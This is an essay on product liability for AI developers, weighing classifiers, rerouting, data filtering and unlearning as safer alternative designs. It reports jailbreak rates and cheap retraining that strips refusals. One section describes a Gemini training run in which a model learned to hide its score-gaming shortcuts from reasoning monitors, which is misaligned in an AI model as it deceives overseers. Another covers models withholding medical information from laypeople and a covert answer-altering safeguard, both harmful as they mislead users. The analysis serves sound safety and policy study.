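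Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version for chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of the machine-generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. When the team applied the same method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the filter refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. How often a filter refuses users' requests therefore depends heavily on how many subjects it covers.

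*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A check that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent of conversations to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system marked 0.05 percent of requests to be refused. It adds about 1 percent to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

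Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the new system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against a version of the older system. The new system's rate is much lower, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the older rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance.

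Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final 2026 system during those tests. However, Anthropic acknowledges that bug bounty participants found one for the first generation, and expert testers outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version with substantial effort and automated tools. Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. One kind of attack cut a model's accuracy on a hard science test from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent, although Anthropic expects that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

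### Would the filter pass the test?

A filter of this kind has been publicly known since January 2025, so a developer that released a model after that date could hardly claim that nobody had thought of one, though it could say that Anthropic withheld some details for security reasons. The 2026 version also uses the guarded model's internal activity, so the company that trained the model could add it, but a company that only rents access to the model could not.

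Because of this fall in cost, filtering that was unreasonably expensive in January 2025 could have become the legal minimum a year later. Suppose a developer spends 1 billion dollars a year running a model that handles 10 billion requests, and each wrongly refused request costs the user 1 dollar in wasted time. At the 2025 rates, the filter would cost 237 million dollars in computing and 38 million in refusals, or 275 million in all. At the 2026 rates, it would cost about 10 million in computing and 5 million in refusals. Under Hand's formula, the developer would need the older filter only if it prevented more than 275 million dollars of expected harm a year, but would need the newer one if it prevented more than 15 million.

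Courts don't require an alternative design to be perfect. The guard in the saw example still left 5 of the original 20 injuries. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) conclude that technical measures can reduce harmful output but not eliminate it. They argue against both broad immunity and broad liability, and want courts to examine technical details closely because rulings will influence which safeguards companies invest in.

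A victim must still show that the filter would probably have stopped the person who caused the harm, and an average success rate is not enough to prove that. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices repeated attacks can close the account. A plaintiff would therefore want logs of the attacker's attempts as well as the published rate.

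Filters work much better against projects that need many answers. If an attacker needs ten detailed answers and has a 60 percent chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, with the 60 percent taken from their most successful tester, and stress that it is only an illustration. The model suggests that the lack of a filter is easier to blame for a weapon that took months of guidance than for a poisoning that needed one leaked answer.

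### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used the model's filter as a selling point. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to vetted users. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

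In tests that did not try to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent them all. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the attacker first.

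This is about as good as evidence of feasibility gets. In *Kim*, the injured driver could show only that Toyota fitted stability control to some other vehicles. Someone injured through a rival's unfiltered model could point to a comparably capable product sold to the public with the safeguard in place. If a vetted user of Mythos 5 hurt someone, the victim could even propose Fable 5 as the safer design, since the two differ mainly in their safeguards. Anthropic could reasonably answer that defenders need the abilities Fable 5's safeguards block.

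Rerouting is also gentler than refusing because the user still gets an answer, but it protects the public only if the weaker model is not dangerous itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that had taken over the conversation.

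Anthropic chose broad filters that rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry so that it could release the model sooner, but users complained that ordinary questions set off the filters. In August the company rewrote the rules so that questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology would get through more often. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that this cut biology reroutings by about 85 percent. Work in virology and toxicology remained restricted because Anthropic's tests had found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a weapon.

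If someone were fatally poisoned in September with help that the June filter would have blocked, the family could propose that filter in court as the safer alternative design, much as the Raines propose OpenAI's former rule on self-harm. Anthropic would answer with complaints from people the June filter had inconvenienced, and a jury would have to weigh those complaints against the death.

Security filters seem harder to target narrowly, because attacking software and repairing it require much the same skills. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than the otherwise identical Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with attacks. A programmer might reasonably consider that a defect in the tool.

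Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard that altered answers to some requests that looked like distillation. AI researchers objected that this could distort their experiments, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed the policy after a backlash that began within hours. Flagged requests now go to the weaker model, and users can see when this happens. WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false alarms. But a hidden safeguard can be worse for safety, because an engineer who doesn't know that an answer is degraded may rely on it.

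### Once the weights are public

All this assumes that the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filter. Refusal training comes with the weights, but whoever holds them can reverse it by training the model further. That takes far less training than building the ability from scratch, because the knowledge is still in the parameters.

A developer also cannot update copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can change the classifiers for every Fable 5 customer the day it discovers a jailbreak.

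Refusal training is therefore a weak alternative design for an open-weight model in a case about deliberate misuse. It still helps people who run the model unaltered, such as a teenager using an app built on it. The victim of a determined attacker would instead have to propose keeping the weights private or removing the dangerous ability. The developer could reply that a model available only through the developer's servers is a different product, as a water gun is a different product from a realistic pellet gun.

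### Harm from withholding an answer

A safeguard can also injure the person it refuses. Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that companies create a new liability when they train models to withhold medical information. He describes a woman who asks a chatbot about persistent headaches, failing side vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot mentions screens and eye strain and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, it names a possible pituitary tumour and recommends an urgent scan.

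Gringras bases this on IatroBench, his study of six frontier models, which found that they withheld critical information from laypeople that they gave to users who seemed to be physicians. He argues that the physician's version is an alternative design that the company has already built and runs every day. A court could also ask the same model the same question as a layperson and as a physician, then compare the answers.

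The patient would still have to prove that the full answer would have changed her outcome. Gringras points out that some courts relax this requirement in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), Washington's supreme court allowed a claim over a missed diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent, even though he would probably have died with a correct diagnosis too.

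Existing law can fairly easily count wrongful refusals as a harm, because the risk-utility test has always counted the harm that a safety device does. In *Barker*, for example, seat belts might have trapped an operator. OpenAI has said that 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day. Even a filter that wrongly refused 0.05 percent of them would leave 20,000 people a day without an answer. The rate would probably be higher for medical questions than for ordinary ones, because medical questions look more like those the filter is meant to block.

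Gringras is probably too confident about the rest of his argument. He treats the ruling in *Garcia* as establishing that a chatbot is a product, but Judge Conway limited it to claims about the app's design and excluded ideas and expression. A complaint that one answer left out a diagnosis looks like a complaint about content. His better argument is that the model treats whole groups of users differently, which is a general trait of the system. He also dismisses the worry that a frightened layperson might misread a frank answer, saying that context and honest statements of uncertainty would prevent this. That is plausible, but comparing answers does not show how patients react to them.

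The physician's version would also be a poor model for dangerous subjects, because anyone can claim to be a doctor. A false claim does little harm when the question is about headaches but a great deal when it is about toxins. A company can set different levels of caution for different subjects. The reassuring answer about eye strain seems to come from training the model to be cautious with patients, not from a filter on weapons, so the company could make the medical answers franker without weakening that filter.

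### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A safeguard may also reduce the signs of a danger while the danger grows. In October 2026, Google reported an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other software can check it for trouble. A training run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. A shortcut here means gaming a task's score without properly doing the task.

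By the end of the run, the model wrote about shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including that features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

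The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google presents it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. An expert who tested this supposedly safer model only by counting suspicious remarks would have reported a 61 percent improvement. A plaintiff who proposes a new kind of training, or a developer that offers such training as proof of care, should therefore have to measure the harmful behaviour directly.

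### The perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that under current doctrine, a developer could be punished for installing a good filter that occasionally fails. His argument starts from the Restatement (Third), which treats a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended, because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects.

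This works well for an air bag. The manufacturer intends the bag to open when sensors detect certain physical conditions. If the bag opens as specified and the passenger is hurt anyway, it has done what the manufacturer intended, so it has not malfunctioned. The passenger would have to show that the design was defective.

Developers usually specify AI safeguards by the result they want, such as not crashing or filtering out harmful content. Because that result is the intended design, any failure to achieve it counts as a malfunction. The developer is strictly liable for a malfunction, however careful it was and even if nobody could have prevented the failure. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax, because a developer that adds a safeguard becomes liable whenever the safeguard is less than perfect.

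A developer with no filter avoids automatic liability for a filter's failures. Suppose that without a filter 100 people would suffer injuries worth 1 million dollars each, and that a filter would prevent 95 of those injuries. A developer with the filter pays for the filter and automatically owes 5 million dollars for the remaining injuries. A rival without one owes damages only to victims who prove a design defect. If fewer than five of the 100 succeed, the rival pays less than the careful developer, despite causing twenty times as many injuries. If most of them succeed, using the filter is much cheaper, so automatic liability discourages safeguards mainly where design claims are hard to win. Claims about AI may well be hard to win because it is difficult to trace harm to a model.

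Developers could reduce the tax by describing their safeguards differently. Anthropic's classifiers block an answer when its score passes a chosen threshold, and the company publishes how often they fail. A filter that lets through a harmful answer scoring below the threshold has worked as specified, like the air bag. A court might accept that description and require a design claim instead. Geistfeld's argument is stronger for refusal training, where the developer has only a goal and a set of examples, and for companies that promise in their advertising that a product will not cause harm.

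### What an informed consumer expects

Geistfeld's solution is to return to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. He reads the section as creating a kind of warranty in tort law that protects consumers when a product malfunctions in a way that defeats their expectations. Unlike a contractual warranty, it applies even if the consumer did not buy the product from the defendant, and the seller cannot disclaim it. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned about the remaining risk do not expect perfection, so an injury alone would not prove a malfunction.

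This removes the advantage of the rival with no filter, because the careful developer would no longer owe damages for every failure. It also suits people who choose to take a risk for a benefit. Someone who buys a car with automated steering, and reads that it can miss a stationary vehicle, can decide whether to use it and when to watch the road.

Bystanders fare much worse under a consumer expectations test. Suppose a developer warns customers that its filter stops 95 percent of attempts to get help with poisons, and a customer gets through and kills a neighbour. The filter performed as informed consumers expected, and the consumer whose expectations count in this case is the poisoner. The neighbour never saw the warning, gained nothing from the model and could not have avoided the risk, but the family's claim could still fail for the same reason as the fertiliser claim in *Gaines-Tabb*.

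Ramakrishnan proposes that courts consider the injured person's expectations instead, but few people know how often a filter for poisons should fail, just as ordinary drivers in *Soule* did not know how a wheel bracket should behave in a collision. A bystander could reasonably expect at most that the developer used the best safeguard it could afford, and a court would have to compare designs to decide whether it did.

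An honest warning could even lower a standard based on what customers expect. If a developer disclosed that its filter stopped only half of the attempts, informed customers would expect nothing better. The neighbour's family would need a design claim, where they could compare that filter with one that stops 95 percent.

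## Does removing a dangerous capability count as a safer design?

Refusal training and filters leave dangerous knowledge in the model, while capability removal aims to produce a model without that knowledge. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns it, or try to erase it after training, which is called unlearning. Removal is attractive as an alternative design in court because anyone who downloads the model also gets the safeguard and cannot simply delete it. The developer could reply that removal doesn't work well enough, or that a model without the knowledge is a different product.

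### Filtering and unlearning, step by step

Nobody can read all of a model's training data, so developers need software to find the dangerous documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a full method. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Software then searched the training data for those terms and kept the roughly 92 percent of documents that contained few or none. A small classifier could score the rest and discard those above a threshold. The strictest version discarded all the rest without using the classifier. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

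The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. It compared them on WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to weapons. A model can score 46 percent on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so the team prepared harder versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of these, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

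To make a finished model unlearn a subject, the developer chooses some text on that subject and some on subjects to keep. RMU, a well-known method from 2024, trains the model further so that its internal activity moves towards random noise when it processes the first kind of text and stays steady for the second. The model then answers as if it lacked the knowledge, but much of it is still there. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that broke leading unlearning methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

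O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it was to put the knowledge back by retraining their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred. The team also retrained models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, much as a business might adapt a model to its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, but had no effect on the filtered models. A safeguard that a customer can remove by accident would be hard to present to a jury as the safer design.

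### Better methods in 2026

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's test of filtering on its own models. A model trained on unfiltered data answered 33.7 percent of WMDP's weapons questions correctly, and one trained on filtered data answered 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It did not significantly reduce scores on general knowledge, programming, or ordinary chemistry and biology. But even the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the trial is weak evidence about a model that could help an expert.

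The trial also showed that a good classifier does not guarantee a good filter. The classifier that scored best on test documents took too much compute to run on everything, so the team tried using it to recheck the documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. A plaintiff's expert would therefore need results from a model trained on the filtered data.

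In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, used about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model would have needed to learn medicine equally well. Filtering whole documents raised the computing needed by a factor of only about 30. Filtering words and fragments slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no measurable effect on other subjects. Undoing it took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method.

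Another method makes the filtering harder to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then paused training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. For a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many, but still only about a ten-thousandth of the tokens the model was trained on.

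Filtering also forces a developer to train a separate model for every combination of knowledge it wants to sell. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by giving a model a removable compartment for each risky subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology compartment but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a compartment after training removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. One training run with four compartments gives 16 possible versions of the model (Anthropic, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*). Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used the method in any of its Claude models.

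### What removal does not stop

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about risky biology. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The team points out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. That would make it harder to blame the model for the harm in a lawsuit.

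Restoring a removed capability by retraining is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. The filtered models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly changed on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the ability, and the computing cost no more than about 80 dollars even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The team estimates that an attacker could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars.

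That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material may be the real obstacle, especially for dangerous subjects, where it would take experts to recognise what is correct. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are available in public databases.

Removal works less well for some abilities than for others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from existing studies that filtering a whole scientific field out of training data gives durable protection, while filtering for toxic language or a very narrow topic does not. It leaves open whether such filtering can separate attacking software from defending it. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 also had difficulty separating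 the two. Removing the ability would restrict users more than those filters do, because a filter can make exceptions for trusted customers.

None of these experiments is close to frontier scale. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, has published a model with a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The trends so far are encouraging, since filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models and was usually harder to undo. But a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or infer the filtered information from permitted documents. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance* warns that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and will not hold up as models improve.

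Companies already filter training data for some large models. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material when it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Casper and colleagues cite a later test that found the filtering ineffective, and say developers disclose too little for others to explain why. A plaintiff could use gpt-oss to show that filtering a large model is practical, but would need results from inside OpenAI or from another source to show that filtering reduces the danger.

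### A van and a Ford

Courts will not compare a product with an alternative that is really a different product. The classic example is the Fourth Circuit's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G.* (1974). A Volkswagen microbus left the road at about 40 miles an hour and hit a telephone pole. A microbus has almost nothing in front of its front seats, and the crash crushed a passenger's leg. Her experts measured a longer distance from bumper to seat in a mid-sized 1966 Ford and concluded that she would have escaped injury in that car. The trial judge agreed with her.

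The appeal court reversed. Volkswagen had put the seats at the front to leave more room for people or cargo in a short, cheap vehicle, and buyers could see this. Nobody expects a convertible to protect them in a rollover as well as a car with a steel roof. The passenger should have compared the microbus with other vans, and Volkswagen had presented unrefuted evidence that it was at least as safe as those. Her experts had not suggested any way to make a van safer while preserving its purpose. The court said Volkswagen would have had a duty to adopt such a change if they had found one that didn't substantially increase the price.

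A juror might well see a general chatbot without advanced virology as the same product with one small part missing. It would still write letters, correct code and explain photosynthesis, and only a few specialists would miss the virology. But a protein model for vaccine researchers would fail at the job they want it for if it excluded viral proteins, and its developer could fairly compare the plaintiff's proposal to the Ford. A programming model that could not identify security flaws would fall between the two, since many programmers need to find such flaws to fix them.

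The developer's argument that removing a dangerous capability hurts specialists is weaker if the capability is confined to a removable part of the model. A single training run could then produce a public version without virology knowledge and a version for vetted laboratories that keeps it. But this has only been shown in research so far, so a plaintiff would struggle to argue that it is a feasible alternative design.

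### Why the fertiliser makers won

The closest precedents on criminal misuse concern fertiliser. The bombings of the World Trade Center in New York in 1993, which killed six people, and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, which killed 168, both led to lawsuits against fertiliser makers. The plaintiffs alleged that the bombers had used the defendants' fertiliser, and that the makers could have treated it to make it much harder to detonate. Treated fertiliser looks like a reasonable alternative design, since farmers could still have spread it on their fields, but neither case reached a jury.

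In *Gaines-Tabb*, the Oklahoma City case, the product claim failed because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. As the Tenth Circuit (1999) explained in a later opinion, Oklahoma judges designs by what the ordinary consumer expects, so the existence of a safer formula could not change the result. A court that weighed risks and benefits would at least have had to consider the safer formula.

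The negligence claim failed because the bombers' crime came between the manufacturer's conduct and the harm. A manufacturer is not liable when such a crime is independent and unforeseeable, according to LexPlug's summary of *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*. The judges thought the bombing unforeseeable partly because so few people could get the right ingredients, mix them properly and set off the result. Tort law makes an exception where the risk of a crime is what makes the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord leaves the front door of a block of flats without a lock. The exception did not help the victims because the court did not consider such a bombing likely enough.

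*Port Authority v. Arcadian* (Roth, 1999) reached the same result under New York and New Jersey law. The owner of the World Trade Center sued several fertiliser makers for negligence and product liability after terrorists bombed the building. The court did not accept that a 1970 bombing in Wisconsin and scattered attacks abroad meant the makers should have foreseen this one. It also reasoned that the terrorists had combined the fertiliser with other materials to make something quite different, and that the maker of an ingredient that is safe in itself generally has no duty to stop a buyer from turning it into something dangerous.

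A defendant may have no duty to guard against a crime even if it was foreseeable. In *Dreisonstok*, the Fourth Circuit quoted a New Jersey decision under which courts must also decide whether imposing that duty is fair, given the relationship between the parties, the nature of the risk and the public interest.

### Pills and guns

The opioid painkiller OxyContin shows that a manufacturer can sometimes make a product harder to misuse without making it less useful. The tablets release their drug over about twelve hours, but people found they could get the whole dose at once by crushing them. In 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve but gave the same pain relief when swallowed whole. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve generic copies of the old version, which amounts to an official judgment that the safer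 design had made the old one unacceptable.

The reformulated OxyContin tablets could not stop people from swallowing too many, and some users switched drugs. Economists who compared states found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Similarly, an attacker who finds that one model lacks virology knowledge can try another. The legal comparison between drugs and AI models is less useful, because federal law closely controls drug formulas, while AI developers can change their training data without similar permission. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a design defect verdict against a generic manufacturer that could not legally change its drug.

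Gun victims have proposed designs such as pistols that fire only for their owner, but their claims are now limited mainly by statute. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), California's supreme court rejected a negligence claim over a massacre at a San Francisco law office because a state law barred plaintiffs from arguing that a gun's risks outweighed its benefits. The legislature repealed that law the following year. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which still allows some design claims but treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole cause of the injury. AI developers have no equivalent protection, so they would have to win on ordinary tort principles, as the fertiliser makers did.

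### Where a model differs from a bag of fertiliser

Frontier developers can test for misuse before they sell anything, so their own evaluations can make it foreseeable, whereas a fertiliser maker learned about bombers mostly from the news. The argument that only a few people could carry out the crime is also weaker here, because the main worry about these models is that they will let more people do it. A developer could reply by citing the disappointing results of the laboratory trial with novices, though that trial used models from 2025.

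A bomber could have bought fertiliser from many farm suppliers, so a safer formula from one maker might have achieved little. Only a few companies make frontier AI models, so if they all removed an ability, an attacker would have far fewer alternatives. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the leaders, and an American court may have trouble enforcing a judgment against their makers.

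A developer cannot blame alteration when someone downloads a model and asks it about pathogens, because that person has not changed the model. Retraining the model to remove its refusals is an alteration, but California excuses the maker only for unforeseeable alterations, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards disabled. Retraining a filtered model on weapons research is a much more drastic change. A developer that had removed the knowledge could argue that the attacker added it, which gives developers a self-interested reason to filter.

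Developers can point out that fertiliser was physically part of the bomb, whereas a model supplies only information, and the attacker must still obtain materials and do the work. A judge might see the model as one more harmless ingredient, or as something closer to the mushroom encyclopedia. The fertiliser cases are a serious obstacle for plaintiffs, particularly in states that look only at consumer expectations. The obstacle is smallest for a plaintiff who has the developer's own test results and sues where courts weigh risks against benefits.

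### Safer designs for open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the other safeguards, including the power to withdraw a dangerous version. OpenAI could reverse the update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, discuss the safeguards still available when a developer publishes a model's weights. A filter supplied with the weights helps honest businesses and stops careless misuse, even though attackers can leave it out. The developer can also release the model in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through its own servers, and published it in full only after safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare,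 but the developer still can't undo the final publication of the weights. The framework describes filtered training data as one of the most durable defences available, though incomplete, and recommends combining it with others.

Removing the capability also fits the rule in *Dreisonstok* better than keeping the weights private does. People choose open-weight models so that they can run them on their own computers, keep their data there and adapt the model to their needs. They can still do all of this with a filtered open-weight model, which lacks only knowledge of one subject, but they can do none of it with a model on the developer's servers.

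The plaintiff would still have to show that removal would probably have stopped this attacker. That is plausible if he used the model as he found it and had little scientific training, because he would not have known what text to collect or whether it was right. It is much less plausible for a trained virologist with a few hundred dollars to spend on retraining. The average cost of retraining is also a poor measure of how much protection removal gives, because once one person publishes a retrained copy, everyone else can download it for free. But fewer hobbyists would probably assemble weapons research than strip out refusals, and sites that host models might more readily remove a copy retrained on such research.

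A developer has to filter training data before training begins, when it cannot yet test what the model will be able to do. If evaluations reveal a dangerous ability in the finished model, filtering means paying for the whole training run again. Courts generally ask what a safer design would have cost if the maker had adopted it from the start, as with a saw guard fitted at the factory. The developer therefore could not count the cost of a second run if it should have foreseen the danger before the first. It could often have foreseen it from tests on its earlier models.

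Removal is therefore the plaintiff's best alternative design when the developer published the weights, the dangerous knowledge belongs to a specialised field that few users need, and the attacker relied on knowledge already in the model. Virology in a general-purpose model comes closest to meeting these conditions, while hacking fits them much less well. Someone injured by an open-weight hacking model might have no better proposal than keeping the weights private, and would then have to persuade the court that a model with private weights was still the same product.

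## How would the weighing of risks and benefits come out for a frontier model?

Under the risk-utility test, a court would compare the cost of a missing safeguard with the harm it would have prevented. A saw maker can estimate that harm from thousands of past accidents, but no frontier model has yet helped to cause a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the harm of one. A worked example with illustrative figures can still show which inputs determine the result.

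### The arithmetic of a filter

A developer sells access to a model on its own servers and has no filter for questions about weapons. A filter would cost 5 million dollars a year, counting the legitimate use it would block, and would remove 80 percent of the risk of a catastrophe. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the filter, and L its cost. Under Hand's formula, the developer should add the filter if

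5 million < 0.8 × p × L.

If the catastrophe would cost 10 billion dollars, the filter is worth having when the yearly chance of the catastrophe exceeds about 1 in 1,600. At 100 billion dollars, the threshold is about 1 in 16,000. These figures are illustrative, but the assumed price of the filter is plausible. Anthropic's published rates implied a cost of about 15 million dollars a year for the large developer in the earlier filter example. At that cost, the thresholds would be about 1 in 530 and 1 in 5,300.

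The 80 percent figure is more of a guess, because tests of filters count the attempts that get through, while a court would need to know how many catastrophes a filter prevents. Even so, if a filter were half as effective, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify it would only double. Experts' estimates of the actual chance differ by far more than a factor of two.

### From 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100

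Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology specialists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and the middle half ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent.

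The high end of that range is 200 times the low end. The two illustrative thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and both fall inside the range. A juror who believed the low figure would reject the filter even for a 100-billion-dollar catastrophe, while one who believed the high figure would require it for a 1-billion-dollar catastrophe.

Results also vary across surveys about AI in general, partly because the surveys define a catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts' average estimate was a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses. Spread evenly, that is nearly 5 percent a year, far above either threshold. But the definition also included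 civilisation-scale damage to democracy and privacy, which a court could hardly value in money. The researchers also warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

Risk estimates can depend heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill over a tenth of the world's people by 2030. The median estimate was 0.08 percent if progress was slow and 1 percent, about twelve times as high, if it was rapid.

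Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on how to reduce it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models ways of funding safety work, first assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and then a 25 percent chance. Changing this assumption affected its estimates of the risk more than its comparisons between policies. Similarly, two experts in court could hold very different values of p and still agree that one filter is better than another at the same price. They would need a value for p only to decide whether the developer had to have a filter at all.

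### A disaster with no history

A clean record is weak evidence that p, the probability of a catastrophe, is small. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, there would still be a 97 percent chance of three years in a row without a catastrophe. Analysts therefore break an unprecedented event into steps and estimate the probability of each one.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk for one narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group makes a virus that starts an epidemic. He estimated how many people have the relevant education, what share of them could make the virus, what share would avoid being stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Assuming attackers had no help from advanced AI, he put the number of capable people at about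 89,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 percent.

He then imagined AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Assuming nobody added safeguards, the number of capable people rose to 981,000 and the yearly chance to 1.05 percent, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. He valued each life at 8.75 million dollars, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which puts the added harm at roughly 100 billion dollars a year.

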